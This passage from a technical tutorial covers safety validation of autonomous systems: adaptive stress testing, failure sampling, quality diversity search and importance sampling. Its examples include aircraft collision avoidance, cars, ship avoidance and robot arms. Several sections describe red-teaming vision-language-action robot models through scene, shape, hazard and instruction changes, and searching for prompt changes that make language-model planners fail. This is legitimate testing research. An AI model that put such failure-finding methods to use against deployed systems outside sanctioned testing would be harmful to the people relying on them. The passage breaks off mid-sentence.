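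A differential version of the method searches for situations where the system under test fails but a baseline system does not. It runs each system in its own simulator, with the same seeds for both. The adversary gains reward when the system under test fails and loses reward when the baseline fails. It also gains more reward the further the baseline stays from failure.

They ran this search from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best rollouts from each. In 28 of these 27,000 rollouts, from 10 starting positions, ACAS X failed where TCAS succeeded. When they swapped the two systems, TCAS failed where ACAS X succeeded in 39 rollouts, from 22 starting positions. The lower count for ACAS X agrees with random sampling on much larger sets of encounters, where ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The counts alone would be weak evidence, because they depend on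 the search settings and several failures can share a starting position.

The individual failures are more useful to engineers. In one, ACAS X failed because it tends to alert later than TCAS. Alerting later avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when both aircraft are changing height quickly. The same kind of search can compare a new software version with the one it replaces.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

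*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The car's program braked for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into it. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would exploit it. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and velocity.

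They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the current positions and speeds and outputs a bell curve from which to draw the next disturbance. A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision:

| Scenario | Tree search: simulated steps | Tree search: reward | Neural network: simulated steps | Neural network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
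| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The neural network found a more likely collision than tree search each time. Part of the difference arose because tree search could not reduce the sensor noise to exactly zero, but the network's collisions were still more likely when the researchers ignored the noise.

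The difference in computation is less clear. Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent the runs needed for a reliable result. A single tree search in the second scenario took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, far fewer than the network used.

To favour likelier failures, the researchers penalised each step by ln(1 + *M*) instead of using the log density. *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single variable is the number of standard deviations from the mean. This penalty reverses the ranking in the worked example. Three 2σ errors receive a total penalty of 3 × ln 3, or 3.3, and one 4σ error receives ln 5, or 1.6, so a search with this reward would return the less likely failure. A penalty of half the square of *M* would have kept the correct order.

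The network also needed access to the simulator's state and separate training for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both requirements with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier disturbances and takes the starting conditions as an input. They split the range of each of five starting conditions in two, giving 32 combinations. The recurrent network found collisions in all 32, compared with 21 for tree search, but it could try many starting points within each combination, while tree search used only the central one. From the central points alone, the recurrent network found 25 collisions, fewer than the 29 found by the older type of network trained separately for each point.

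### Uses in 2026

Recurrent networks suit simulators assembled from different companies' components, because each company may hide how its part works. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used one as an adversary to test a ship's collision-avoidance system. The adversary steers several other ships by choosing points for them to sail through, and its reward encourages interception but discourages abrupt turns. The researchers report that the trained adversary works across different encounters and can be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. A tester could therefore reuse it when the software changes.

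*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) searches for collisions in simulated traffic on real street layouts from four accident-prone parts of Hong Kong. An adversary controlled one vehicle, and a standard driver model controlled the rest. Adding penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp steering and other unnatural driving raised the share of searches that found a collision from 75.6% to 85%. The reward contains no probabilities, so the collisions are smoother but not necessarily the most likely. Li and colleagues also describe work that applies adaptive stress testing to language models used as planners, by searching for prompt changes that cause failures.

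### Unavoidable and repeated failures

In two of the three pedestrian scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who turned towards the car. Only the scenario with a single pedestrian starting 4 m away suggested a repair, which was to make the car watch people approaching the kerb. If the specification counts every contact as a failure, the search will return the most likely contact, whether or not the car could have avoided it. An optimiser also tends to converge on one answer, so repeated searches keep finding variants of the same failure.

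In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found both problems in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. The ordinary search returned 25 failures, and in every one a pedestrian walked too close to a stopped car. They tried two changes to the reward, in separate experiments.

The first change used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a road user gets too close. The search counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the rollout. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the ordinary search mostly found collisions that were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of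 the rollout. In one collision, sensor noise led the car to drive into the pedestrian without stopping.

This result follows partly from the definition of the new reward, which excludes blameless collisions. It also depends on the researchers' assumptions of no reaction time and braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which let a car at 25 mph stop in about 9 m. A reaction time of half a second would raise the safe distance to about 16 m under the same rules, and change which collisions count as the car's fault. The rules also apply only once a collision is imminent, so they would not have penalised the Waymo car in Santa Monica for approaching a school queue at 17 mph.

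The second change addressed repetition by giving each new failure a bonus for its average distance from the paths of failures already found. In the simulation with two cars and two pedestrians, the 25 failures then included two useful new kinds: 4 in which the car came too close to a pedestrian through its own fault, and 6 in which one car came too close to the other. The pedestrian was still at fault in the remaining 15. The researchers left combining the two rewards for future work. Other methods are designed to find varied failures from the start.

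Experts can also guide the search by identifying critical states, the moments in a rollout that look dangerous. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) applied this to a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, where the adversary chose actions such as "brake" or "change lane left" for the eight nearest vehicles. The researchers had no suitable probabilities for these actions, so they had people label moments from earlier rollouts as dangerous or safe and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The adversary earned more reward for moments that the network rated as dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

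In one of two starting set-ups, this raised the median share of unsafe moments in the failing rollouts to 32%, from 21% for a search guided by distance alone. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, which determined which moments were unsafe, are separate from the human labels, so the improvement does not simply reflect the reward. The car behaved badly for longer before it crashed, which makes an unavoidable crash less likely, but this is little evidence of how many different faults the search found. Without probabilities in the reward, the search also no longer looks for the most likely failure.

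The researchers also tried to identify critical states without human labels. For each moment, they compared the car's own estimate of the value of its best action with the average for all its actions. A large gap means the choice of action matters a lot. This helped only slightly, because a car boxed in at a safe distance has one good action and several terrible ones, so it scores as critical although nothing is wrong. And when a crash is already inevitable, all the actions are equally bad, so the score is low.

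A tester can also start the search from a dangerous state instead of rewarding the adversary for reaching one. Corso and colleagues describe a tree search that begins with a failure and works backwards, checking by simulation that each earlier state still leads to it. This method was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system, but it needed more computation. It requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state, so it can't be used on compiled software with a hidden memory, such as the ACAS X prototypes.

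## Searching for many different failures

The most likely failure may account for very few of the failures that occur. In the earlier example of one failing sequence and ten thousand less likely ones, engineers who fixed only the most likely sequence would still see 99.9% of the failures.

A single example of failure can also suggest too narrow a repair. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, tested a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft on a pad while its readings of position and tilt contain errors. Two separate groups of steady errors make the craft drift off the pad, and an engineer who saw only one kind of drift might correct for it and leave the other untouched. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of rollouts, but those failures resembled only 3% of a reference set collected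 by brute force. For software that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground, the share of the reference set was 0.2%.

Researchers look for varied failures mainly by drawing them at random, in proportion to how often each would occur in use, or by filling a grid with the worst failure of each type.

### The failure distribution

The failure distribution is the probability distribution over disturbance sequences, given that they end in failure. For a sequence *x* that makes the robot fail,

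*p*(*x* | failure) = *p*(*x*) / *P*(failure),

and for any other sequence it is zero. *P*(failure) is the total probability of failure. Dividing by it keeps the proportions, so a failure that is twice as likely as another in use is also twice as common among the samples. If the disturbance model is right, a thousand samples resemble a thousand incident reports from a fleet.

The direct way to sample failures is to run random rollouts and keep the ones that fail. The lander failed about once in 1.8 million rollouts, so Delecki and colleagues needed 2 billion rollouts to collect 1,000 failures for the reference set. That would take one processor core about 520 days.

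### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids many of those wasted rollouts by starting at a failure and exploring from there. The simplest version repeats these steps:

1. Make a small random change to the current failing sequence, and run the result.
2. If the new sequence doesn't fail, keep the current one.
3. If it fails and is at least as probable as the current one, move to it.
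4. If it fails but is less probable, move to it with probability *p*(new) / *p*(current), and otherwise keep the current one.
5. Record the current sequence, even if it has not changed.

Over a long enough run, the chain records each failure in proportion to its probability. The tester doesn't need to know *P*(failure), because it cancels out of the ratio in step 4.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) gives a simple case with one disturbance, *s*, which follows a standard normal distribution. The system fails when *s* is above 5 or below −5. Suppose the chain is at 5.2. It always accepts a move to 5.1, which is more probable. It accepts a move to 5.4 with probability exp(−(5.4² − 5.2²) / 2), or about 35%. It never accepts a move to 4.9, because that rollout is safe. If it makes only small moves, the chain will therefore never reach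 the failures below −5, although they are just as common as those above 5.

One remedy is to run several chains from different starting points. This finds more of the separate groups, but the number of samples in each group then partly depends on where the chains started. If one group is a hundred times as likely as another and five chains start in each, the two will look equally common.

Another remedy is to smooth the boundary between safe and failing rollouts. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as a rollout approaches and passes the failure threshold. The chain can then move through near misses instead of stalling whenever a proposed rollout is safe, but too much smoothing fills the samples with rollouts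 that aren't failures.

Random changes also become inefficient when a sequence contains hundreds of numbers, since most changes make the sequence less probable or stop it from causing a failure. The 2023 study used gradients to choose better changes. Its method found failures more efficiently than two black-box methods, and across more of the disturbance space, but it doesn't work on black-box systems because it needs gradients. The repair method RADIUM uses similar sampling to find failures and improve the policy against them.

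### Generating failures with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. During training, a program adds noise to each example in many small steps, and the network learns to undo each step. Image generators use the same technique. Diffusion models are suited to modelling failures because a single model can represent several separate groups of them.

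The model needs failures to learn from, but the tester starts with none. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, addressed this by training the model on its own output. In their simulation, a car enters a four-way intersection from the south, and a second car enters from any of the four roads. The first car measures the second's relative position and velocity 23 times. Each measurement has four numbers, with an error in each, so a disturbance sequence contains 92 errors. The robustness value is the smallest distance between the cars, and zero means a collision.

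The researchers first drew random errors, ran the simulation and trained the model on all the results. They set a cutoff at the robustness value that separated the worst 10% of these rollouts from the rest. They used the model to generate errors intended to give robustness values between zero and this cutoff, simulated them, and lowered the cutoff to the worst 10% of the new batch. They then retrained the model only on the old and new rollouts at or below the lower cutoff, and repeated the process until the cutoff stopped falling. The model also takes the cars' starting positions and speeds as an input, so a tester can request failures from any starting situation. The 2024 lander study used a similar loop but with a fixed starting point.

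To check the results, Wang and colleagues ran about 770 million random simulations over three weeks and collected at least 1,000 collisions for each direction. They compared the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a bell curve to the most dangerous samples. Coverage is the share of the reference collisions that have a generated collision close by:

| Second car comes from | Collisions in random sampling | Diffusion model: share of runs that collide | Cross-entropy: share of runs that collide | Diffusion model: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage |
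|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | No collisions |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

From the south, the model produced collisions about 150,000 times as often as random sampling, but from the north only about six times as often, after 90 hours of training. The cross-entropy method had a higher collision rate from the north, but it concentrated on a kind of collision that is rare in the reference set and missed more of the others. Wang and colleagues describe the model's lower rate as an occasional trade-off, because generating many kinds of failure means including some that are harder to trigger.

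The model still generated nothing similar to more than half of the reference collisions from the west. The researchers also chose the level of sensor noise to give a reasonable number of collisions, so the rates in the table don't describe a real car. Measuring coverage also requires a reference set, which a tester can collect only when failures are common enough, or rollouts need little enough computation, to find a thousand failures by brute force.

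### Quality diversity search

Sampling failures in proportion to their probability can miss the rare kinds. If one kind makes up a thousandth of all failures, a thousand independent samples have a 37% chance of containing none of it. Quality diversity search keeps rare kinds by giving each one its own place in a grid, called an archive. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the best-known version, MAP-Elites.

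The tester first chooses a few behaviour measures, which describe what happened in a rollout, and divides each into ranges. For the warehouse robot that must stay more than 2 m from people, the measures might be its speed at the closest approach and where the worker was at that moment. Each cell holds the scenario with the lowest robustness value found so far, in metres:

| Robot's speed | Worker in front | Worker to the side | Worker behind |
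|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m/s | 0.9 | −0.3 | Empty |
| 0.5 to 1 m/s | 0.4 | 0.2 | Empty |
| Above 1 m/s | −1.1 | Empty | Empty |

The algorithm picks a stored scenario at random, changes it slightly and runs it. It stores the new scenario if the matching cell is empty or if the new robustness value is lower than the one there. Suppose the next three rollouts are:

- **Fast, worker in front, −0.8 m.** The algorithm discards this scenario, even though it is a failure, because the cell already holds a worse one.
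- **Medium speed, worker to the side, −0.1 m.** It replaces the 0.2 m scenario, and the archive gains a third kind of failure.
- **Medium speed, worker behind, 1.5 m.** The algorithm stores it because the cell is empty, although the robot passed easily.

The algorithm keeps the third scenario, which an ordinary optimiser would discard, because a small change to it may produce the first failure with a worker behind the robot. The algorithm would be unlikely to reach that failure directly from a scenario with the worker in front.

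*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) applied the method to robots that share control with simulated people, and used two scores for an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here 6 of 9, which differs from the coverage of a reference set described above. The QD-score is the total quality of the scenarios in all filled cells, so it rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a worse failure for one already filled. Neither score is a count of failures, which occupy only three cells in this example.

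A tester without a robustness value can search for novelty alone. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers this approach for learned policies because a test often doesn't show how close the policy came to failing.

Each added measure multiplies the number of cells, which limits how many measures a tester can use. If each measure is split into ten ranges, two measures give 100 cells and six give a million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, addressed this by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions. A search with 800 rollouts can't fill a million cells, so more cells are not always better.

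It is hard to improve on choosing at random which stored scenario to change. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tried favouring scenarios whose offspring seemed likely to stay in the archive. On a simulated arm and two walking tasks, a moderate preference did no better than random choice, and a strong one lowered the QD-score.

### Q-DEG: changing the scene around a robot arm

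Vision-language-action models are neural networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They can do well on familiar tasks but fail when the camera or lights move. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in ten simulated tasks, including picking up the bowl next to the plate. Their method, Q-DEG, keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene. In *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation*, Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026) present a companion method that keeps the scene fixed and searches for accurate rewordings of the instruction that make the robot fail.

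Q-DEG describes each scene with 25 numbers: the positions of the objects and the light, the position and angle of the camera, and the colours of the background and reflections. Changing these numbers can produce a scene that no longer matches the instruction, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate. A program then moves the objects back just far enough to match the instruction again, and the search is penalised for needing the correction.

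The robot attempts each scene four times, and the scene's score is the share of attempts that fail, except that it is zero if all four fail. This discards scenes that may be impossible and ensures that every scene kept has at least one success to learn from. But four attempts give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the robot would succeed 10% of the time, it fails all four attempts 66% of the time, so the search discards many scenes that are hard but possible. If it would succeed 95% of the time, it fails at least once in four attempts 19% of the time, and the scene then counts as a useful failure.

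Zhao and colleagues derived their behaviour measures from the policy's internal activations instead of choosing them by hand. At the start of each rollout, they recorded the output of the last layer before the one that produces actions, which contains between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers depending on the model. They reduced these to the two combinations that varied most between scenes and used those as the axes of a 100 × 100 grid. Two scenes therefore count as different if the policy's initial activations differ along these axes, whether or not a person would notice the difference between the scenes.

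An optimiser called CMA-ES samples scenes eight at a time from a bell curve over the 25 numbers, and moves the curve towards scenes with high rewards. The reward is the scene's failure score minus a threshold for its cell. Each threshold starts at zero and rises by a tenth of the gap whenever a scene scores above it. If the first scene in a cell scores 0.75, its reward is 0.75 and the threshold rises to 0.075, so a second scene with the same score gets 0.675. The reward for staying in one cell gradually shrinks, so the search moves elsewhere. If the threshold jumped straight to 0.75, the second scene would get no reward, and the optimiser would have little to guide it.

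The researchers compared Q-DEG with two other searches, each with 3,200 rollouts. One made random changes that stayed close to the default scene. The other used CMA-ES to maximise the failure score, with no reward for variety. On two of the three models, the CMA-ES search found about as many useful scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. On π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG found the most useful scenes. Q-DEG's scenes were also the most varied on all three models, as measured with an image-recognition network that the search had not used.

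Next, they fine-tuned each model on its own rare successes. They took the shortest successful rollout from each useful scene, added 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting, and trained the model to imitate these examples. They held back a fifth of the scenes for testing. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Model | Test scenes | Before fine-tuning | After random scenes | After CMA-ES scenes | After Q-DEG scenes |
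|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Default | 97 | 69 | 83 | 90 |
| | Random | 29 | 39 | 38 | 49 |
| | CMA-ES | 28 | 38 | 25 | 30 |
| | Q-DEG | 55 | 51 | 37 | 56 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Default | 96 | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| | Random | 56 | 82 | 69 | 78 |
| | CMA-ES | 46 | 53 | 48 | 76 |
| | Q-DEG | 47 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| π0.5 | Default | 98 | 86 | 94 | 96 |
| | Random | 77 | 78 | 83 | 88 |
| | CMA-ES | 55 | 49 | 69 | 58 |
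| | Q-DEG | 38 | 62 | 70 | 82 |

Fine-tuning on Q-DEG scenes gave every model its best average result across the four kinds of test scene. The average rose from 61% to 79% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 67% to 81% for π0.5, but only from 52% to 56% for π0-FAST, which lost 7 points on the default tasks and gained only about one on Q-DEG's own scenes. Varied training scenes seem to have helped the models cope with failures found by other searches, but there were exceptions. On CMA-ES scenes, π0.5 did better after training on CMA-ES scenes than on Q-DEG scenes, and π0-FAST did better after training on random ones. All the test scenes came from searches against the original models, so these results don't show how easily a new search would find failures in the fine-tuned models.

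Zhao and colleagues also ran tests on a real Kinova arm, using a version of π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations of two tasks. Each search had 832 simulated rollouts, and the original model received the same amount of extra training as the others. The robot attempted each task 20 times with each model, and succeeded if it brought its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The model trained on Q-DEG scenes reached the bowl most consistently. With the original model, the arm often went to an empty spot to the upper right of one bowl, and with the model trained on CMA-ES scenes, it often went to the lower right of that bowl. The results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because a success rate of 50% over 20 attempts is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way, and the robot didn't have to lift anything.

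### Changing an object's shape

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. Shape was not among Q-DEG's 25 features. The method fixes some points on a digital model of the object, moves others, and bends the surface smoothly between them. A person or a vision-language model chooses which points to move. The search tests each shape in simulation from many starting positions, keeps the shapes on which the robot succeeds least often, and changes a few of their points again.

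Across 22 household objects, the search reduced a grasping program's success rate by an average of 76%, which would take a success rate of 80% down to 19%. For two policies that insert a plug into a socket, the success rate fell by 67% to 78%. For a policy that opens drawers, it fell by 62% when the vision-language model chose the points and by 99% when a person chose them. With a strict limit on how far the points could move, the reductions across the three tasks were still between 43% and 61%.

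The researchers 3D-printed some of the shapes. A real arm inserted the ordinary plug in 90% of attempts, but it inserted two altered plugs in only 22.5% and 55%. Another arm's success rate fell from 80% to 30% with an altered mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% with an altered screwdriver.

The policy might fail on an altered plug because the plug can't fit. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the policy on each of these two plugs in simulation, and the real arm then inserted them in 90% and 82.5% of attempts, which showed that both fit. In simulation, one of the copies got worse at inserting the ordinary plug, and its success rate fell from 96% to 87.5%. The researchers didn't retrain the grasping program, so there is less evidence that its failures were avoidable. The search also doesn't explain why the shapes it finds cause failures.

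### Placing a hazard in the robot's path

A robot can finish its task and still do something dangerous on the way. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures by adding one hazardous or fragile object to a scene and leaving the instruction unchanged. To vary the failures, it used ten types of hazard scenario, each combining a kind of harm with a way that harm develops. Some violations happen in a moment, some build up through repetition, and others require one event to follow another.

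RedVLA first records where the robot's gripper normally travels and closes, and places the object there. After each rollout, it finds the point where the gripper came closest to the object, or closed nearest to it, and moves the object 1 cm towards that point. It stops when the robot does the unsafe thing, or after ten moves.

Across six vision-language-action models, the robot behaved unsafely in 65% to 95.5% of test rollouts, with the lowest rate for OpenVLA, the weakest model, and the highest for π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97% of ordinary tasks, compared with OpenVLA's 76.5%, but its unsafe rate was 90.5%. A capable robot reliably follows the path on which the tester has placed a knife, while a weaker one may never get that far, so a higher unsafe rate doesn't necessarily mean that a better model is worse at avoiding hazards. In most unsafe rollouts, the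 robot completed the task or at least touched an object it needed, so it had not simply broken down.

Zhang and colleagues tested real robot arms running π0 and π0.5, with a knife placed on the target object and cups along the route. The robots picked up the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of attempts, with ten attempts per task. They also trained a program to detect danger from π0's internal activations and stop the robot. In simulation, it reduced the unsafe rate from 91% to 31% on familiar tasks and from 98% to 47% on two new ones. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 4 and 10 percentage points respectively.

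### Judging diversity

A thousand failures on a list may all be versions of one fault. Testers who have no reference set often measure variety by the average distance between pairs of failures, as Zhao and colleagues did with images of their scenes, but this average can be high even when there are few kinds of failure. If failures are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the average distance between two of them is about 0.33. If half sit at 0 and half at 1, it is about 0.5, although there are only two kinds. Counting filled cells would reveal this, but the count depends on cell size. It is safer to report both measures, and to use at least one that the search was not designed to increase.

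Even failures that are far apart on every measure may share a cause, so engineers need to group the failures, for example by clustering, and trace them to faults before they can say how many distinct problems a search has found.

### Comparing with random search

To show that a search works well, researchers need to compare it with random sampling that uses the same number of rollouts and the same limits on what may change. Otherwise, a high failure count may only mean that the robot is fragile. In the shape experiments, randomly moving the points that the vision-language model had chosen reduced grasping success by 65%, compared with 76% for the full search, so most of the drop came from changing the shape at all.

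The results of random search also depend on how it samples scenes. Zhao and colleagues tried sampling every feature evenly across its full range, instead of staying near the default scene. For π0-FAST, this found no useful scenes, because the robot failed every attempt in the scenes it produced. It found an average of 29 useful scenes for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. After fine-tuning on the scenes found for it, π0.5 averaged 76% across the four kinds of test scene, compared with 69% for random scenes near the default and 81% for Q-DEG. Q-DEG therefore led random search near the default by 12 points and random search across the full range by 5.

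Random sampling can look worse than it is if archive coverage is the only measure. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that evenly spread scenarios tend to cluster in a small part of the behaviour space, so they fill few of the archive's cells. Quality diversity search is designed to fill the archive, so it usually covers more cells, even if the extra ones are of no interest to engineers.

### How the measures limit the search

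The warehouse archive sorts failures by speed and the worker's position. With a worker in front, the robot might fail in one rollout because of glare and in another because it mistakes a dark jacket for a shadow. Both failures may belong in the same cell. If they do, the algorithm keeps only the one with the lower robustness value, so the tester won't learn that there were two problems even if the search runs longer.

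A well-chosen measure can separate failures by cause. For robots that infer what a person wants, *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) uses the highest probability that the robot gives to a wrong goal as a measure. The archive then contains both failures caused by a wrong guess and failures in which the robot guessed correctly.

Internal activations remove the need to guess which measures matter, but they can still miss important differences between scenes. Q-DEG records them only at the start of a rollout, so two scenes with similar initial activations share a cell even if one ends in a missed grasp and the other in a dropped bowl. Scenes with and without a glass obstacle may also share a cell if the policy can't perceive the glass. The two combinations of activations that Q-DEG keeps account for only about half of the variation. A tester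 can check for missed differences by repeating the search with different measures and seeing whether new kinds of failure appear.

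## Estimating how often the system fails

The simplest way to estimate the probability that a robot will fail in use is plain Monte Carlo sampling, which involves drawing disturbances from the disturbance model, running the robot, and dividing the number of failures by the number of rollouts. A varied collection of failures isn't enough to estimate this probability.

### The error of plain sampling

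Let *P* be the true failure probability and *N* the number of rollouts. If a tester repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would scatter around *P* with a standard deviation of √(*P*(1 − *P*) / *N*). Dividing this by *P* gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − *P*) / (*NP*)) ≈ 1 / √(*NP*).

*NP* is the expected number of failures, so the precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and 1% takes about 10,000. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* gives the example of a failure probability of one in a million, where a relative error of 1% takes 10 billion rollouts. The rule of three requires far fewer rollouts because it only sets an upper limit on the failure probability.

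Suppose a robot faces a single disturbance, *x*, which follows a standard normal distribution, and fails whenever *x* is above 4. The failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. A tester would not normally know this probability, but here we can use it to check each method. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million rollouts for a relative error of 10%. At one second per rollout, that takes 37 days.

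### Importance sampling

Nearly all of those rollouts use harmless disturbances. Importance sampling draws disturbances from a different distribution, *q*(*x*), under which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. The correction comes from rewriting the failure probability, which is the integral of *p*(*x*) over all the disturbances that cause a failure:

*P* = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*.

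The second integral is the average of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over draws from *q*, with safe draws counting as zero. The tester therefore draws *N* disturbances from *q*, adds up the weights *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) of those that cause a failure, and divides by *N*. A disturbance that is a thousand times more likely under *q* than under *p* has a weight of one thousandth.

In the example, let *q* be a normal distribution centred on 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The weight is then exp(8 − 4*x*), and about half the rollouts fail. Four draws might give:

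| Draw | Result | Contribution (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | Safe | 0 |
| 4.1 | Failure | 22.5 |
| 4.6 | Failure | 3.0 |
| 5.3 | Failure | 0.2 |

The average is 6.4 per 100,000, about twice the true value. The estimate is poor, but it used only four rollouts, and plain sampling with the same number would almost certainly have given zero.

The number of rollouts needed depends on how much the contributions vary. The average of their squares is e¹⁶ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or about 5.5*P*². Subtracting the square of the mean, *P*², leaves a variance of 4.5*P*², so the relative error after *N* rollouts is √(4.5 / *N*). Getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 450 rollouts, while plain sampling needs about 7,000 times as many.

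The best *q* is the failure distribution. Every draw would then fail with a weight of exactly *P*, so a single rollout would give *P*. But constructing that distribution requires knowing *P*, so practical methods approximate it.

### Missing a failure region

Now suppose the robot also fails when *x* is below −4. The true failure probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. The distribution centred on 4 produces a value below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws, so in practice the tester sees only failures above 4. After 450 rollouts the estimate is still about 3.2 in 100,000, with an apparent relative error of 10%, which puts the true value about ten standard errors away. Extra rollouts reduce the apparent error without bringing the estimate closer to the true value.

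This estimator is unbiased because *q* gives some probability to every failing disturbance. If a draw of −4 ever came up, its weight would be about 26 billion, enough to make up for all the estimates that were too low. An unbiased method can therefore be wrong almost every time it is used. Very large weights are the usual sign of a badly chosen *q*, but none of the failing rollouts here has one.

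A partial check is to average the weights of all the rollouts, including the safe ones. In the long run this average must be 1, because the probabilities in *p* add up to 1. In a typical batch of 450 draws from the distribution centred on 4, it is about 0.2, so the rollouts have covered roughly a fifth of the probability in the disturbance model. The rest is untested and may or may not contain failures.

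*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a common basis for such bounds, requires an upper limit on the weight of a failing rollout. Once values below −4 count as failures, sampling from the distribution centred on 4 gives weights with no such limit.

A tester who knows about both regions can draw half the disturbances from a distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4. This gives the correct probability, again with a 10% error after about 450 rollouts. It therefore helps to search for varied failures before estimating their probability. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, build the sampling distribution from failures that adaptive stress testing has found. The estimate is likely to omit any kind of failure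 that the search missed.

### Learning where to sample

Testers rarely know where to centre *q*, so they use methods that find out. The cross-entropy method moves the sampling distribution towards the failures in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of disturbances and run them.
2. Keep the worst 10%, or all the failures if more than 10% fail.
3. Fit a new distribution to these, counting each in proportion to its weight.
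4. Repeat until the fit is to actual failures, then use that distribution for the final estimate.

In the example where only draws above 4 are failures, the worst 10% of draws from the standard normal distribution lie above 1.28 and average 1.76. When the second batch is centred on 1.76, its worst 10% lie above 3.04 and have a weighted average of 3.3. When the third batch is centred on 3.3, about a quarter of its draws exceed 4, and the weighted average of those failures is 4.2, so three batches are enough to find a good centre.

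When failures occur on both sides, a single bell curve fits them poorly. It may drift to one side and miss the failures on the other, or spread out to cover both. In this example, spreading out raises the number of rollouts needed to about 1,750, and the number of extra rollouts grows quickly with the number of variables. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, notes that the standard method can get stuck in this way and proposes a version that fits several bell curves. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also adapts a mixture of distributions, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000.

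Multilevel splitting doesn't fit a distribution at all. It breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The tester runs a batch, keeps the worst 10%, and notes the cutoff. Markov chain Monte Carlo then makes changed copies of the survivors, all at least as bad as the cutoff, until the batch is full again. In the example, successive cutoffs fall at about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the fifth batch exceeds 4, so the estimate is

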